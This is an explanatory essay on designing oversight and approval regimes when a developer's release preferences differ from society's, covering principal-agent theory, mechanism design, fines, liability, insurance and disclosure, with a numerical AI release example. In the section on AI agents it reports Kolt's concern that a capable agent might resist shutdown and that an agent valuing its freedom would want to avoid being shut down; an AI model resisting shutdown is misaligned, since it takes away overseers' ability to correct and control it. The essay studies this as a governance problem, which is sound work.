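# Designing oversight and approval regimes when decision-makers' preferences differ from society's

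## How a firm's release decision can differ from society's

Many products, such as medicines, aircraft, financial products and AI systems, carry risks that fall partly on people other than the firm that sells them. Governments respond with oversight and approval regimes, which are rules about what a firm must show, pay or refrain from doing before and after it releases such a product. The firm usually controls the release and knows more about the product than anyone outside. That knowledge helps everyone if the firm weighs gains and harms as the public would, but makes the firm's decisions hard to correct if it doesn't.

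Four parties matter in a release decision. Society is everyone whom the release affects, including the firm's owners and customers. The regulator acts for society and writes the rules, but it knows only what others tell it or what it can test. The developer is the firm that builds the system and wants to release it. It has the test results, and it decides whether to release the system unless a rule forbids the release. A reviewer, such as an auditor or an outside evaluator, examines the system and reports to the regulator.

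Economists study such arrangements with the principal-agent model, in which an agent makes a decision that it should make on behalf of a principal. In Ross's (1973) version, each has their own preferences, and the agent picks an act whose payoff depends partly on chance. Ross included the relation between the state and the governed among his examples. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, added that the principal typically moves first by setting a rule that ties the agent's reward to what the principal will be able to observe. Arrow conceded that the term "agent" can sound odd for someone who does damage, but he still treated a polluter as society's agent because the polluter makes a choice that affects society and that society cannot fully observe. Here the regulator stands in for society as the principal. The basic model assumes that the regulator wants what society wants, although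 an industry sometimes captures its regulator and steers it toward the industry's interests.

### A numerical example

Suppose a developer has finished a system and must decide whether to release it. Release yields a benefit of 10, which goes to the developer. If the system is harmful, release also causes harm of 100. The developer bears 5 of that, perhaps through lost customers and repair costs, and other people bear 95. If the developer does not release the system, everyone gets zero. Let p be the probability that the system is harmful, with p = 0.3 unless stated otherwise.

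| | System harmless | System harmful | Expected value at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Everyone else | 0 | −95 | −28.5 |
| Society as a whole | 10 | −90 | −20 |

The developer's expected payoff from release is 10 − 5p, where p is the probability of harm. This is positive even when harm is certain, so the developer always releases. Society's expected payoff is 10 − 100p, which is positive only when p is below 0.1. When p is 0.3, the developer still releases, although society's expected loss is 20. It does so because others bear almost all of the expected harm, and this happens without any mistake or concealment on its part.

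Assuming that the developer receives the whole benefit is a simplification. It would hold for a monopolist that charges users everything the system is worth to them, which is how *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models an AI developer.

### Where the divergence comes from

Preference divergence is a difference between what the developer and society would choose given the same information. In the example, its only source is harm to others, which economists call a negative externality. Making the developer bear somewhat more of the harm changes its decisions little. With a share of 10 instead of 5, it would still release anything short of a certain disaster. With a share of 50, it would release whenever p is below 0.2, including cases between 0.1 and 0.2 where society would not. Its threshold equals society's only when it bears all 100. Acemoglu and Lensman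 (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a matching result in a model where several sectors adopt a risky new technology, finding that adoption is inefficient when firms do not take all of the social damage into account.

Even a developer that bore the full harm could choose differently from society if it were more optimistic. Suppose both would release a system only if they put its risk below 0.1, but the developer's estimate is always a third of society's. The developer would then release systems that society rates at anything up to 0.3. Optimism is different from better information. A developer with favourable test results that the regulator has not seen may be right to think the risk is low, and society would agree after seeing them. An optimistic developer would still disagree with society when both had the same evidence.

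Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than society, and they illustrate the disagreement about AI with three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have dismissed such fears as overblown. Forecasters also disagree widely. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, cite a survey on extreme risks from AI in which the 75th percentile estimate is about 100 times the 25th. This is good evidence that informed people disagree, but much weaker evidence that developers are more optimistic than society, since Hinton himself worked for a developer. There is a separate reason to expect optimism among developers who release. If ten developers with similar systems estimate the risk independently and any of them may release, the one with the lowest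 estimate is the most likely to do so, even if the ten are right on average.

Attitudes to risk can also differ. Suppose the developer bears all the harm, shares society's estimate of p, and cares only about the average result, so it releases the system if p is below 0.1. Society may dislike a large loss more than in proportion to its size. A standard way to express this, which Koh and Sanguanmoo also use, is to give an outcome worth x the utility −exp(−γx), where a larger γ means more aversion to risk. With γ at 0.02, society wants release only if p is below about 0.035. Between 0.035 and 0.1, the developer would release the system but society would want it kept back, even though both would make the same choice if they knew whether it was harmful.

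Finally, a developer may gain more from release than society does, because part of its profit may be business taken from rivals. If 6 of the 10 came from rivals, the social benefit would be 4, and society would want release only below 0.04. How much a firm stands to gain depends on its market. UChicago Harris (2026), describing a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, reports that a developer's choice between moving fast and being careful may depend on its incentives, on how the market is organised and on government policy.

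A developer can also be more cautious than society would like. If users gained another 10 beyond what they pay, society's threshold would rise to 0.2, and a developer that bore the full harm would hold back systems that society wants. This is a real possibility because inventors seldom capture the full value of their inventions, and a regime that guards only against hasty release will sometimes make the excessive caution worse. In the running example, the developer and society both gain 10, care only about averages, and accept the same p, so their decisions differ only because some of the harm falls on others.

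### Hidden action and hidden information

If the regulator could see everything, it could easily deal with divergence by computing p, comparing it with 0.1 and giving an order. Arrow distinguished two obstacles to this, hidden action and hidden information. Economists more often call them moral hazard and adverse selection, terms borrowed from insurance that he thought fit only special cases.

Hidden action means that the principal cannot observe what the agent does. Suppose the developer could spend 3 on safety work that would cut p from 0.3 to 0.05. The work would save society 25 in expected harm and, net of its cost, raise the value of the release from −20 to 2. But the developer's own expected loss would fall by only 1.25, so it skips the work. The regulator can't tell from the outcome whether the developer did the work, because a careless developer avoids causing harm 70% of the time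 and a careful one still causes harm 5% of the time. Arrow pointed out that chance is essential here, because if the action alone determined the outcome, the principal could infer the action from the outcome.

Hidden information means the agent knows something the principal does not. The regulator may see the release and still not know whether it was the right decision. Suppose the 0.3 probability of harm is an average. Half of all finished systems have a probability of 0.05 and the other half 0.55, and each developer knows from its own tests which kind it has. The first best is the outcome society would choose with all the information and full control, which here means releasing the safer half and stopping the rest. Each safer system is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to society, so the first best is worth an average of 2.5 per finished system.

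The regulator cannot learn which systems are safer by asking developers. Release is worth 9.75 to a developer with a safer system and 7.25 to one with a riskier system, so both will say that theirs is safer. If the regulator can only ask, its best policy is to forbid every release. This avoids an average loss of 20 per system but gives up the gain of 2.5 from releasing only the safer systems.

Hidden action and hidden information tend to occur together in practice. How thoroughly a developer tests its system is a hidden action, and the test results are hidden information.

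### What a rule can achieve

Mechanism design theory deals with both problems. A mechanism is a rule that turns people's messages into outcomes, such as who may release, who pays and who must stop. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, calls a plan incentive compatible if being honest and obedient is each participant's best policy when the others are too. The honesty requirement addresses hidden information, and the obedience requirement addresses hidden action. The rule "release if you report a low risk" is not incentive compatible, because a developer with a riskier system does better by lying.

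A regulator could try countless other rules, with questionnaires, interviews, appeals and several rounds of each. The revelation principle makes the search manageable. In plain words, whatever any rule achieves when people lie and disobey as it suits them, some other rule achieves while making honesty and obedience their best policy. Two lines are enough to illustrate it:

- Original rule: release if you report a low risk. Both kinds of developer report a low risk, and both release.
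- Honest equivalent: release whatever you report. Both kinds of developer tell the truth, and both release.

The same proof works for any rule. It replaces the old rule with a trustworthy mediator who asks everyone for their true information, works out the lies each person would have told under the old rule, and carries out what that rule would have produced from those lies. As Myerson puts it, anyone who wanted to lie to the mediator would have had a reason to lie to himself under the old rule, and in equilibrium nobody has such a reason.

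The regulator need only consider honest rules. In the example, every developer prefers release to no release, so if the two reports led to different chances of release, every developer would send the more favourable one. An honest rule based on reports alone must therefore treat both reports alike, however the questions are designed. For the chances of release to differ, the two reports must also differ in some other consequence. The popular account of the 2007 economics prize, *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel*, gives an environmental example in which firms that claim high costs of cutting emissions must be held to a low level of activity, because otherwise every firm would make the claim.

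A fee can also separate safer systems from riskier ones. Suppose the regulator charges 8 for permission to release. A developer with a safer system pays, because release is worth 9.75 to it. One with a riskier system would lose 0.75 by paying, so it stays out. The regulator achieves the first-best outcome without seeing any test results. But this works only because the developer bears a small part of the harm, and only if the regulator knows that the benefit is 10. If the benefit were 12 for some developers and 8 for others, the fee would sort systems by profit instead of risk, letting through riskier systems from the first group and keeping out safer ones from the second.

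Three further conditions limit what any such rule can do. One is the participation constraint, which requires that taking part leave no agent worse off than staying away. A fee above 9.75 would drive out the safer systems as well. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes work from the early 1980s by Baron and Myerson, and independently by Sappington, on how to regulate a monopolist whose costs the regulator cannot see. The best scheme balances capturing the firm's profit against encouraging efficient output, and must leave the firm enough to stay in the market.

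Limited liability can also make a firm's release decision differ from society's. By law or in practice, a firm cannot lose more than its assets. A firm worth 20 can lose only 20 whether it causes harm of 100 or 1,000, so threatening to take more than 20 does not make it more cautious.

The remaining condition is commitment, the ability to bind oneself in advance to a rule one may later want to break. Once a developer has paid the fee of 8, the regulator knows that release is worth 9.75 to the developer and could charge 9.5 next time. A developer that foresees this may prefer to pretend to be a riskier one. The Academy's survey calls the general problem the ratchet effect. Myerson gives a political version, in which investors invest only if they have a credible guarantee that the government will not later seize their capital. His proof assumes a trustworthy mediator, but a regulator has to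 earn that trust or find a way to bind itself to its own rules.

When people hold private information, even the best rule that induces honesty will often fall short of the best outcome possible if everyone's information were known. Myerson gives the example of a sale in which the object is worth 0 or 80 to the seller and 100 or 20 to the buyer, each with even odds, and each side knows only its own value. If a mediator always splits the difference between the reported values, the seller has a reason to lie, because a seller with value 0 expects 30 from honesty and 45 from claiming a value of 80. The best honest plan that treats the two sides alike removes this incentive by sometimes calling off a sale that would have benefited both, with an overall probability of one in twelve. Approval rules involve the same kind of sacrifice. A regulator that rejects some safe systems may be doing as well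 as anyone in its position could, so occasional mistakes of this kind do not by themselves prove that the rule is bad.

The revelation principle guarantees that honesty is one equilibrium, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that other, worse equilibria may also exist. The principle can fail when several principals independently set rules for the same agent, as national regulators do for a firm that sells in many countries.

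Arrow had a broader reservation about principal-agent models. He observed that the relation between patient and physician fits the theory almost perfectly, yet the physician's fee does not depend on whether the patient recovers. Complicated contracts are hard to write, understand and check, so people use simple ones. Superiors judge performance by criteria that nobody could have stated in advance, and professional ethics and reputation restrain people in ways that payments do not capture. In the running example, the 5 that the developer bears has to account for all of these influences, and it may be too low for a firm that cares a great deal about its name.

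Sanctions change the developer's payoffs, and disclosure and evidence requirements change what the regulator knows. Staged release and limits on discretion change what the developer can do, while approval and delegated review change who decides.

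## Sanctions: fines and liability after harm

A sanction is a loss that a court or regulator imposes on a firm after a violation or harm. It can be a fine paid to the state, damages paid to the victims, or the loss of a licence. The firm decides for itself whether to release a system, and pays if the release causes harm. The regulator doesn't need to know in advance how risky the system is. It only has to notice the harm, trace it to the firm and collect payment.

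### How large the fine must be

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice. People offend when they expect to gain more from the offence than from other uses of their time. Suppose an offence brings a gain of Y, and the authorities convict the offender with probability q and impose a punishment equivalent to losing F in money. The offender's expected utility is qU(Y − F) + (1 − q)U(Y), where U is the value the offender puts on each outcome. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, this comes to Y − qF, so deterrence depends on the probability of conviction times the size of the sanction. A fine of 100 imposed half the time deters such a person as much as a fine of 500 imposed a tenth of the time.

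In the running example, the developer gains 10 from release and loses 5 if the system is harmful, which has probability p. If the regulator also fines the developer F in a fraction q of harmful cases, the developer's expected payoff becomes 10 − p(5 + qF). Society's is 10 − 100p. The two are equal when qF is 95, the part of the harm that falls on other people. If the regulator can trace harm to the developer half the time, the fine must be 190. The developer then releases only when p is below 0.1, as society would want.

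Such a fine also deals with hidden information. With a fine of 190, release is worth 5 to a developer with a safer system (p = 0.05) and −45 to one with a riskier system (p = 0.55), so only the safer systems are released. Unlike the release fee of 8, a fine for harm still works when benefits vary, because each developer weighs the harm against its own gain.

Becker also asked how much society should spend on catching offenders, adding up the net damage from offences and the costs of catching, convicting and punishing people. A fine costs society almost nothing beyond collection, because someone else receives the money the offender loses, while a prison sentence also requires guards and buildings. If offenders care only about the average fine they can expect, society can halve the chance of conviction, double the fine, and save on police and courts without losing deterrence. It can keep repeating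 this, so the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous fine. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished offenders severely but convicted few of them.

Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, showed that the expected punishment should equal the net cost of changing the level of punishment enough to produce one more crime. Setting it equal to the damage is a special case, because this net cost may be more or less than the damage. For example, a stiffer fine that prevents an offence also saves the cost of a trial. The figure of 190 leaves out such costs.

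Becker cited early evidence that offenders respond this way. Smigel and Ehrlich had compared the rates of seven felonies across American states and found fewer offences where conviction was more likely or punishment heavier. The probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. In Becker's theory, this implies that offenders like risk, because risk-averse people would respond more to the size of the punishment. Other differences between the states might explain these results, however. The felonies were also crimes such as burglary and car theft, so the results are weak evidence of how a company would respond to a fine.

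### Limited assets, optimism and untraceable harm

A fine of 190 has its full effect only on a developer that can pay it. If the developer's assets cap the fine at 60, its expected payoff from release is 10 − 35p, so it releases whenever p is below about 0.29. When p is between 0.1 and 0.29, it releases systems that society would hold back. Shavell (1986) analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, named after the legal term for a party that can't pay what it owes. In one of his examples, an electric utility with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

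Limited assets can also weaken the incentive to take care. Under the capped fine, the safety work from the earlier example is still worthwhile for the developer, because it costs 3 and saves 8.75 in expected losses by cutting p from 0.3 to 0.05. Suppose a further precaution costs 1.5 and cuts p from 0.05 to 0.01. It would reduce society's expected losses by 4 but the developer's by only 1.4, so the developer skips it. In Shavell's model, injurers with very few assets take no care, and those with more assets take more care.

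These results assume strict liability, under which a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care, and Shavell showed that this gives a judgment-proof firm a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose a court would count the further precaution as part of due care. A developer that takes it owes no damages, so its expected cost is 1.55, made up of 1.5 for the precaution and 0.05 for its own share of the harm. Skipping the precaution would cost 1.75 on average, so the developer now takes it. But a careful developer pays nothing for the harm it still causes to others, so the negligence rule does not deter it from releasing a system that has a 0.3 probability of harm even after every reasonable precaution.

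A developer with ample assets may still respond too weakly to liability because it is optimistic about the risk. If it thinks the risk is half what society thinks, full liability leads it to release whenever society's estimate is below 0.2. The regulator could bring the threshold back to 0.1 by raising the fine to 390, but a developer with accurate beliefs would then hold back anything with a risk above 0.05, including systems that society wants. The regulator would have to know how optimistic each developer is to set the right fine, and a tax on risky systems would have the same problem.

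Another problem is that some harm can't be traced to a firm. If someone uses an AI system to write malicious software, for instance, the victim may never learn which system it was. To make the developer bear the full harm, the fine must be 95/q, where q is the probability of tracing the harm, so the fine grows as tracing becomes less likely.

| Probability of tracing the harm | Fine needed | A developer that can pay only 60 releases if p is below |
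|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 190 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 380 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 950 | 0.91 |

With p at 0.3, a capped fine of 60 barely deters release when the regulator traces half of all harm. If it traces less than about 47%, the developer releases. The regulator cannot use Becker's cheap policy of rare but enormous fines against this developer, which can never lose more than 60.

### Insurance, bonds and other remedies

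Governments often respond to the judgment-proof problem by requiring liability insurance, as most American states do for car owners. Firms with few assets have little reason to buy it voluntarily. Shavell pointed out that if someone with assets of $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would go towards liability that the buyer would otherwise never have paid. In the running example, an uninsured developer with a safer system and assets of 60 expects to pay 1.5 in fines or damages, while full cover at a fair price would cost it 4.75.

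Suppose the regulator makes full insurance compulsory, and the insurer knows how risky each system is. The fair premium is then 4.75 for a safer system and 52.25 for a riskier one, so developers release only the safer ones. This is the first-best outcome, but it requires the insurer to know what the regulator could not find out. An insurer that can't tell the two kinds of system apart would have to charge 28.5 for both. Release is worth less than 10 to either kind of developer, so no developer would release a system.

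Insurance can also make developers less careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives to reduce risk when insurers can observe care, but weakens them when insurers can't. A fully insured developer whose premium doesn't depend on its safety work would save only 1.25 by spending 3 on that work. Without insurance, it would have up to 60 at stake and would do the work. Governments have sometimes restricted insurance because of this concern. Shavell noted in 1986 that the Soviet Union barred liability insurance, apparently for fear that it would dilute deterrence, and that Western countries also prevented its sale for a time.

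The regulator could instead require developers to hold a minimum level of assets, say 190. This would reduce excessive risk-taking by keeping out developers that can't pay for the harm they might cause. But as Shavell pointed out in the 2005 paper, it would also keep out some that should take part. In his earlier paper, he gave the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude firms that could pay the $100,000 and would still find the plant worth operating. In the running example, a developer with a safer system and assets of 60 would rightly release it under the capped fine. An asset requirement of 190 would prevent the release, and society would lose 5.

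A bond is a deposit that the developer makes before release and forfeits if the regulator traces harm to it. This stops the developer from paying that money to shareholders before a claim arrives. But a developer with only 60 can't post a bond of 190 unless someone lends it the rest, and the lender would have to judge the risk much as an insurer would. A bond also ties up money, and if holding 190 on deposit cost more than 5 in total (about 2.6%), even a developer with a safer system would not release it.

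Punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, can make up for harm that goes undetected. If the courts catch half of all harm, they could award victims their loss of 95 and add another 95 as punishment, which restores the sanction of 190. But punitive damages don't solve the problem of limited assets, because a developer that has already lost all 60 has nothing left to pay the punitive part.

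Sanctions can also fall on the people who run the firm. Shavell thought that extending liability to other parties would reduce risk to the extent that they had assets and could control what the firm did. Criminal liability can deter even people with nothing to lose financially, though prison is costly to society. A personal sanction can also be much smaller than one on the firm. Suppose the manager who decides on release receives a tenth of the benefit, or 1, and cares only about their own gains and losses. With a detection probability of 0.5, a personal loss of 20 is enough to set the manager's risk threshold at 0.1. A loss of 200 would make the manager far too cautious, blocking every system with a risk above 0.01.

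Another proposal, "shared residual liability" (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025), would make frontier AI companies jointly cover catastrophic damages beyond what a single firm could pay. It is modelled on the American state associations that guarantee the obligations of failed insurers. In the example, the developer would pay 60 and its rivals the other 130. This would help the victims, but the developer would still have only 60 at stake. According to a version of the proposal in Lawfare, shared exposure would give firms a reason to monitor each other. Whether that would change the developer's decision depends on what its rivals could find out about an unreleased system and whether they could stop it.

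### Liability or safety rules in advance

Since none of these remedies works everywhere, a regulator may prefer to set safety rules before release. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that bear on the choice:

- how much private parties know about the risks compared with the authorities
- whether those parties could pay in full for the harm
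- how likely they are to escape a lawsuit
- what each system costs to administer

The case for liability is stronger when firms know more about their risks than a regulator does, because they can weigh risks the regulator can't see. The case for rules set in advance is stronger when firms have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause, or a good chance of escaping suit. Administrative costs often favour liability, since courts need to act only after harm, whereas a regulator has to check careful and careless firms alike.

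AI developers know more than regulators, but some of the harm they might cause could exceed their assets or be hard to trace. In the running example, whether liability works better than a ban depends on how much developers can pay. A regulator that can't tell safer from riskier systems can ban them all, which leaves society with a payoff of zero. With a detection probability of 0.5, liability does better if developers can pay more than about 26, because they then don't release the riskier systems and society gains an average of 2.5 per finished system. If developers can pay only 25, they release both kinds and society loses 20 on average, so the ban is better.

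Shavell argued that society's choices broadly make sense on these criteria. Liability mostly handles ordinary accidents, while governments directly regulate many activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he concluded that it is generally better to use both. Regulation alone is inadequate because the regulator knows too little to set the right standard for everyone, and liability alone is inadequate because some injurers would escape suit or be unable to pay.

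Safety rules also need sanctions, but these can be much smaller than sanctions for harm. Suppose the regulator requires the safety work that costs 3, and inspectors catch half of the developers that skip it. Skipping the work saves a developer 3 but raises its own expected loss by 1.25, so any fine above 3.5 makes compliance worthwhile. If the developer paid only after causing harm, the fine would have to exceed 14. Even a developer with few assets could pay 3.5. But the regulator has to know which work to require and how to check that it was done. Shavell (1986) added that a firm that follows the rules doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may still release too much.

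There is good evidence that enforcing safety rules can reduce harm. California's workplace safety agency chose some employers for inspection at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and injury costs fell 26%, although the second estimate was much less precise. The researchers found no evidence of losses in employment or sales, or of more firms closing.

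Random selection makes this much stronger evidence than the comparisons of crime rates between states. But inspectors can point out hazards as well as penalise them, and the study doesn't separate the effect of their advice from the effect of the threat of a fine. The study also relies on workplace injuries being common enough to count. A regulator trying to prevent a rare catastrophe would have no comparable way to tell whether its inspections were working.

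### Catastrophic harm from AI

Liability is weakest against catastrophic risks because even a large firm may be unable to pay for the harm. Such a firm has no financial reason to spend money making the worst outcomes less severe, but no less likely, if even the less severe outcomes would bankrupt it.

Chen and Hua, writing in *The Economic Journal* in 2026, modelled AI that can harm third parties in ordinary ways but may also cause extreme harm for which full liability is impractical. They found that courts can curb excessive autonomy in AI systems and improve welfare by making firms pay more than the actual harm in ordinary cases, even if this discourages some research and development. A well-designed liability rule can produce the efficient amounts of both autonomy and research that reduces AI's general risk. But if research can target extreme risk specifically, liability can't achieve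 full efficiency, probably because research that prevents only extreme harm doesn't reduce the damages a firm pays in ordinary cases. Regulation that limits extreme risk directly can then do better.

Some proposals accept that a developer can't pay for everything and try to make a smaller amount reliably collectable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow set of catastrophic AI accidents. Limited means that the developer's liability is capped, and exclusive means that victims can claim only from the developer. A cap may make insurance easier to obtain, but other people still bear any harm above it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses nuclear power as a precedent and covers only catastrophes that remain insurable, which leaves the largest possible losses to other instruments.

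### When an AI agent makes the decision

Becker's rule assumes that the decision-maker dislikes losing money. This may not hold for an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human help. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that these agents don't by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. Reputational damage may not deter them either. Shutting down an agent is an alternative, but this may be expensive if people rely on it for important work, and a capable agent might resist.

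Developers could try to build agents that do care about penalties, but Kolt thinks this could backfire. An agent that valued its own money could have a conflict of interest with the person it works for, and an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to avoid being shut down.

Like AI agents, corporations don't feel the loss of money, as Kolt acknowledges, citing the legal scholar Lawrence Solum. Fines work on corporations because the people who own and run them care about money. Courts can apply the same approach to AI agents by holding developers responsible for what their agents do. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, takes this approach. Under the bill, an AI model cannot bear legal responsibility, and a developer may not defend itself by saying that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The bill also classes the development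 and release of frontier models as abnormally dangerous and makes developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

Under such a law, the developer decides how much to leave to the agent and pays if the agent decides badly. The developer can respond sensibly only if it can predict the agent's behavior fairly well. If it overestimates how well the agent will behave, it will delegate too much, for the same reason that an optimistic developer releases too much.

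## Disclosure and verification of what the firm already knows

Sanctions leave the release decision to the developer, and they are a poor deterrent if the developer can't pay. A regulator that knew each system's risk could instead approve the safer systems and stop the riskier ones before they did harm. The developer often has this information in its test results. Whether the regulator can get it depends largely on whether anyone can check what the developer reports.

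According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theoretical studies of direct communication assume either that the informed party can say whatever it likes or that its information is verifiable, so it can withhold the information but can't falsify it.

### Claims that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. They found that the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

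Suppose a system has a hazard score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, and only the developer sees it. The regulator wants to impose safeguards whose strength matches the score, while the developer wants them 10 points weaker. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the safeguards imposed and those it wants. If the regulator believed exact reports, a developer whose system scored 70 would report 60. The regulator would know this, so exact reports can't be credible.

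A rougher report can be credible. Suppose developers say only whether the score is above or below 70. The regulator then sets safeguards of 35 after a low report and 85 after a high one. A developer with a score of exactly 70 wants 60, which is 25 points from either level, so it is indifferent between the two reports. Developers with lower scores prefer 35 and those with higher scores prefer 85, so nobody has a reason to lie.

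This developer can credibly communicate at most two intervals. If it wanted safeguards only 1 point weaker, it could credibly distinguish seven intervals, and if it wanted them 25 or more points weaker, it could communicate nothing. More generally, Crawford and Sobel found that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are more similar. In the running example, the developer wants to release its system however risky it is, so the regulator learns nothing from its unsupported claims.

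### Why silence can reveal bad news

Verifiable evidence changes this, because a developer with good results can prove them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the consequences with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, but only the seller knows how many are inside. Any label must be true, but it can be vague. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty.

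By the same reasoning, compulsory insurance could work where it would otherwise fail because insurers can't tell safer systems from riskier ones. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of system, with risks of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07. Each developer knows its own risk and must insure against a harm of 95 to other people. An insurer can check any test results a developer shows it, and charges 95 times its best estimate of the risk.

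| Risks of the developers still silent | Average risk | Premium for a silent developer | Premium for the safest of them if it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 0.04 | 3.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 0.05 | 4.75 | 2.85 |
| 0.05, 0.07 | 0.06 | 5.70 | 4.75 |
| 0.07 | 0.07 | 6.65 | 6.65 |

If everyone stayed silent, the safest developers would pay 3.80, so they disclose and pay 0.95. That raises the average risk among those still silent, which raises their premium. The next safest developers then have even more reason to disclose, and this continues until only the riskiest are silent. Economists call this unravelling. The insurer ends up knowing every developer's risk without any law requiring disclosure.

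The insurer can work through all these steps by reasoning alone. Grossman stressed that buyers need no past experience with a seller, because they can work out who would gain from staying silent. He also showed that the argument applies to a monopolist, which matters for new products because they often have only one seller. He concluded that a law against lying makes a law requiring disclosure unnecessary when checking and communication cost nothing. Even the law against lying may be unnecessary, since honest sellers would guarantee their statements and buyers would treat a statement without a guarantee as silence.

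When facts about a product's quality are impractical to describe or check, but buyers can easily see whether it breaks down, a warranty can replace disclosure. Grossman found that buyers should be suspicious of any seller that offers less than a complete warranty. A developer could similarly offer to pay for all the harm its system causes, which would cost far more on average for a riskier system. But the offer is convincing only if the developer has enough money to honor it.

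In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) made a similar argument about what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which data to show a decision-maker. The decision-maker assumes the worst about anything withheld, so the interested party does best to disclose everything relevant. This would help the regulator that faces equal numbers of systems with risks of 0.05 and 0.55, and that had to ban them all when developers could only make unsupported claims. If results are verifiable, the regulator can refuse release to any developer that doesn't disclose them, and developers with safer systems will disclose theirs. Society then gains the first-best average of 2.5 per finished system.

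However, the sellers in both models gain from every improvement in the buyer's opinion, whereas a regulator often only approves or rejects. If the average risk is below 0.1, it may approve systems without seeing any evidence. A developer with good results then has no reason to disclose them, and if nobody discloses, silence doesn't suggest that a system is riskier than average. Unravelling requires another reward for safety, such as a lower insurance premium or more customers. The developer must also keep some of that reward, because it would stay silent if the regulator used good results to set a fee that took the whole benefit of release.

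The other important condition is that the decision-maker can tell when someone is withholding information. Milgrom noted that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

### When silence may mean that there is no evidence

In practice, a developer that shows no results may not have any. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. The explanation that later researchers took up is that investors don't know whether a silent manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

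Suppose 5% of finished systems are harmful, and a developer with evidence knows for certain whether its own system is harmful. Developers without evidence can't prove that they have none. Assume all developers with good results disclose them, perhaps because customers like to see them.

If 80% of developers hold evidence, then out of 100 systems, 76 are harmless and have developers who can prove it. The other 24 developers are silent, and 5 of their systems are harmful. A silent developer's system therefore has a 5/24, or about 0.21, chance of being harmful, and the regulator rejects it.

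If only 30% of developers hold evidence, 28.5 out of 100 disclose good results and 71.5 are silent. The silent developers' systems include the same 5 harmful ones, but the risk that any one of these systems is harmful is now about 0.07, so the regulator approves them all. On average, 1.5 of the approved systems are ones their developers know to be harmful.

More generally, if a share e of developers hold evidence, silence implies a risk of 0.05/(1 − 0.95e).

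| Share with evidence | Risk implied by silence | Regulator's response to silence | Known-harmful systems released, per 100 | Harmless systems blocked, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.07 | Approve | 1.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.10 (just under) | Approve | 2.5 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.12 | Reject | 0 | 38 |
| 80% | 0.21 | Reject | 0 | 19 |
| 100% | 1 | Reject | 0 | 0 |

The regulator approves silent developers when fewer than about 53% of developers hold evidence, and blocks them when more do. Approval is the right decision below that threshold, given what the regulator knows, but society still loses 90 on each system whose developer knows it is harmful. When 30% of developers hold evidence, this loss averages 1.35 per finished system. Above the threshold, the regulator also blocks harmless systems whose developers have no evidence to show. Silence is likely to be least informative about a new technology,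 because few firms will have done the relevant tests.

### Mandatory testing, registration and penalties

If the regulator approves developers that stay silent, developers have a reason not to find out how risky their systems are. In the example, release is worth 9.75 on average to a developer that has done no tests. If the developer tested its system and withdrew it if it was harmful, release would be worth 9.5 on average, before the cost of the test. A law that only requires developers to disclose what they know makes this worse, because it burdens only those that run tests.

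If every developer has to test, one that shows no results cannot claim that it never tested, so its results must be bad. The regulator then approves the 95% of systems that are harmless, and society's average gain per finished system rises from 5 to 9.5. In this example, the requirement is worthwhile if a test costs less than 4.5. Real tests are less conclusive, so the regulator must also decide how much evidence to require for approval.

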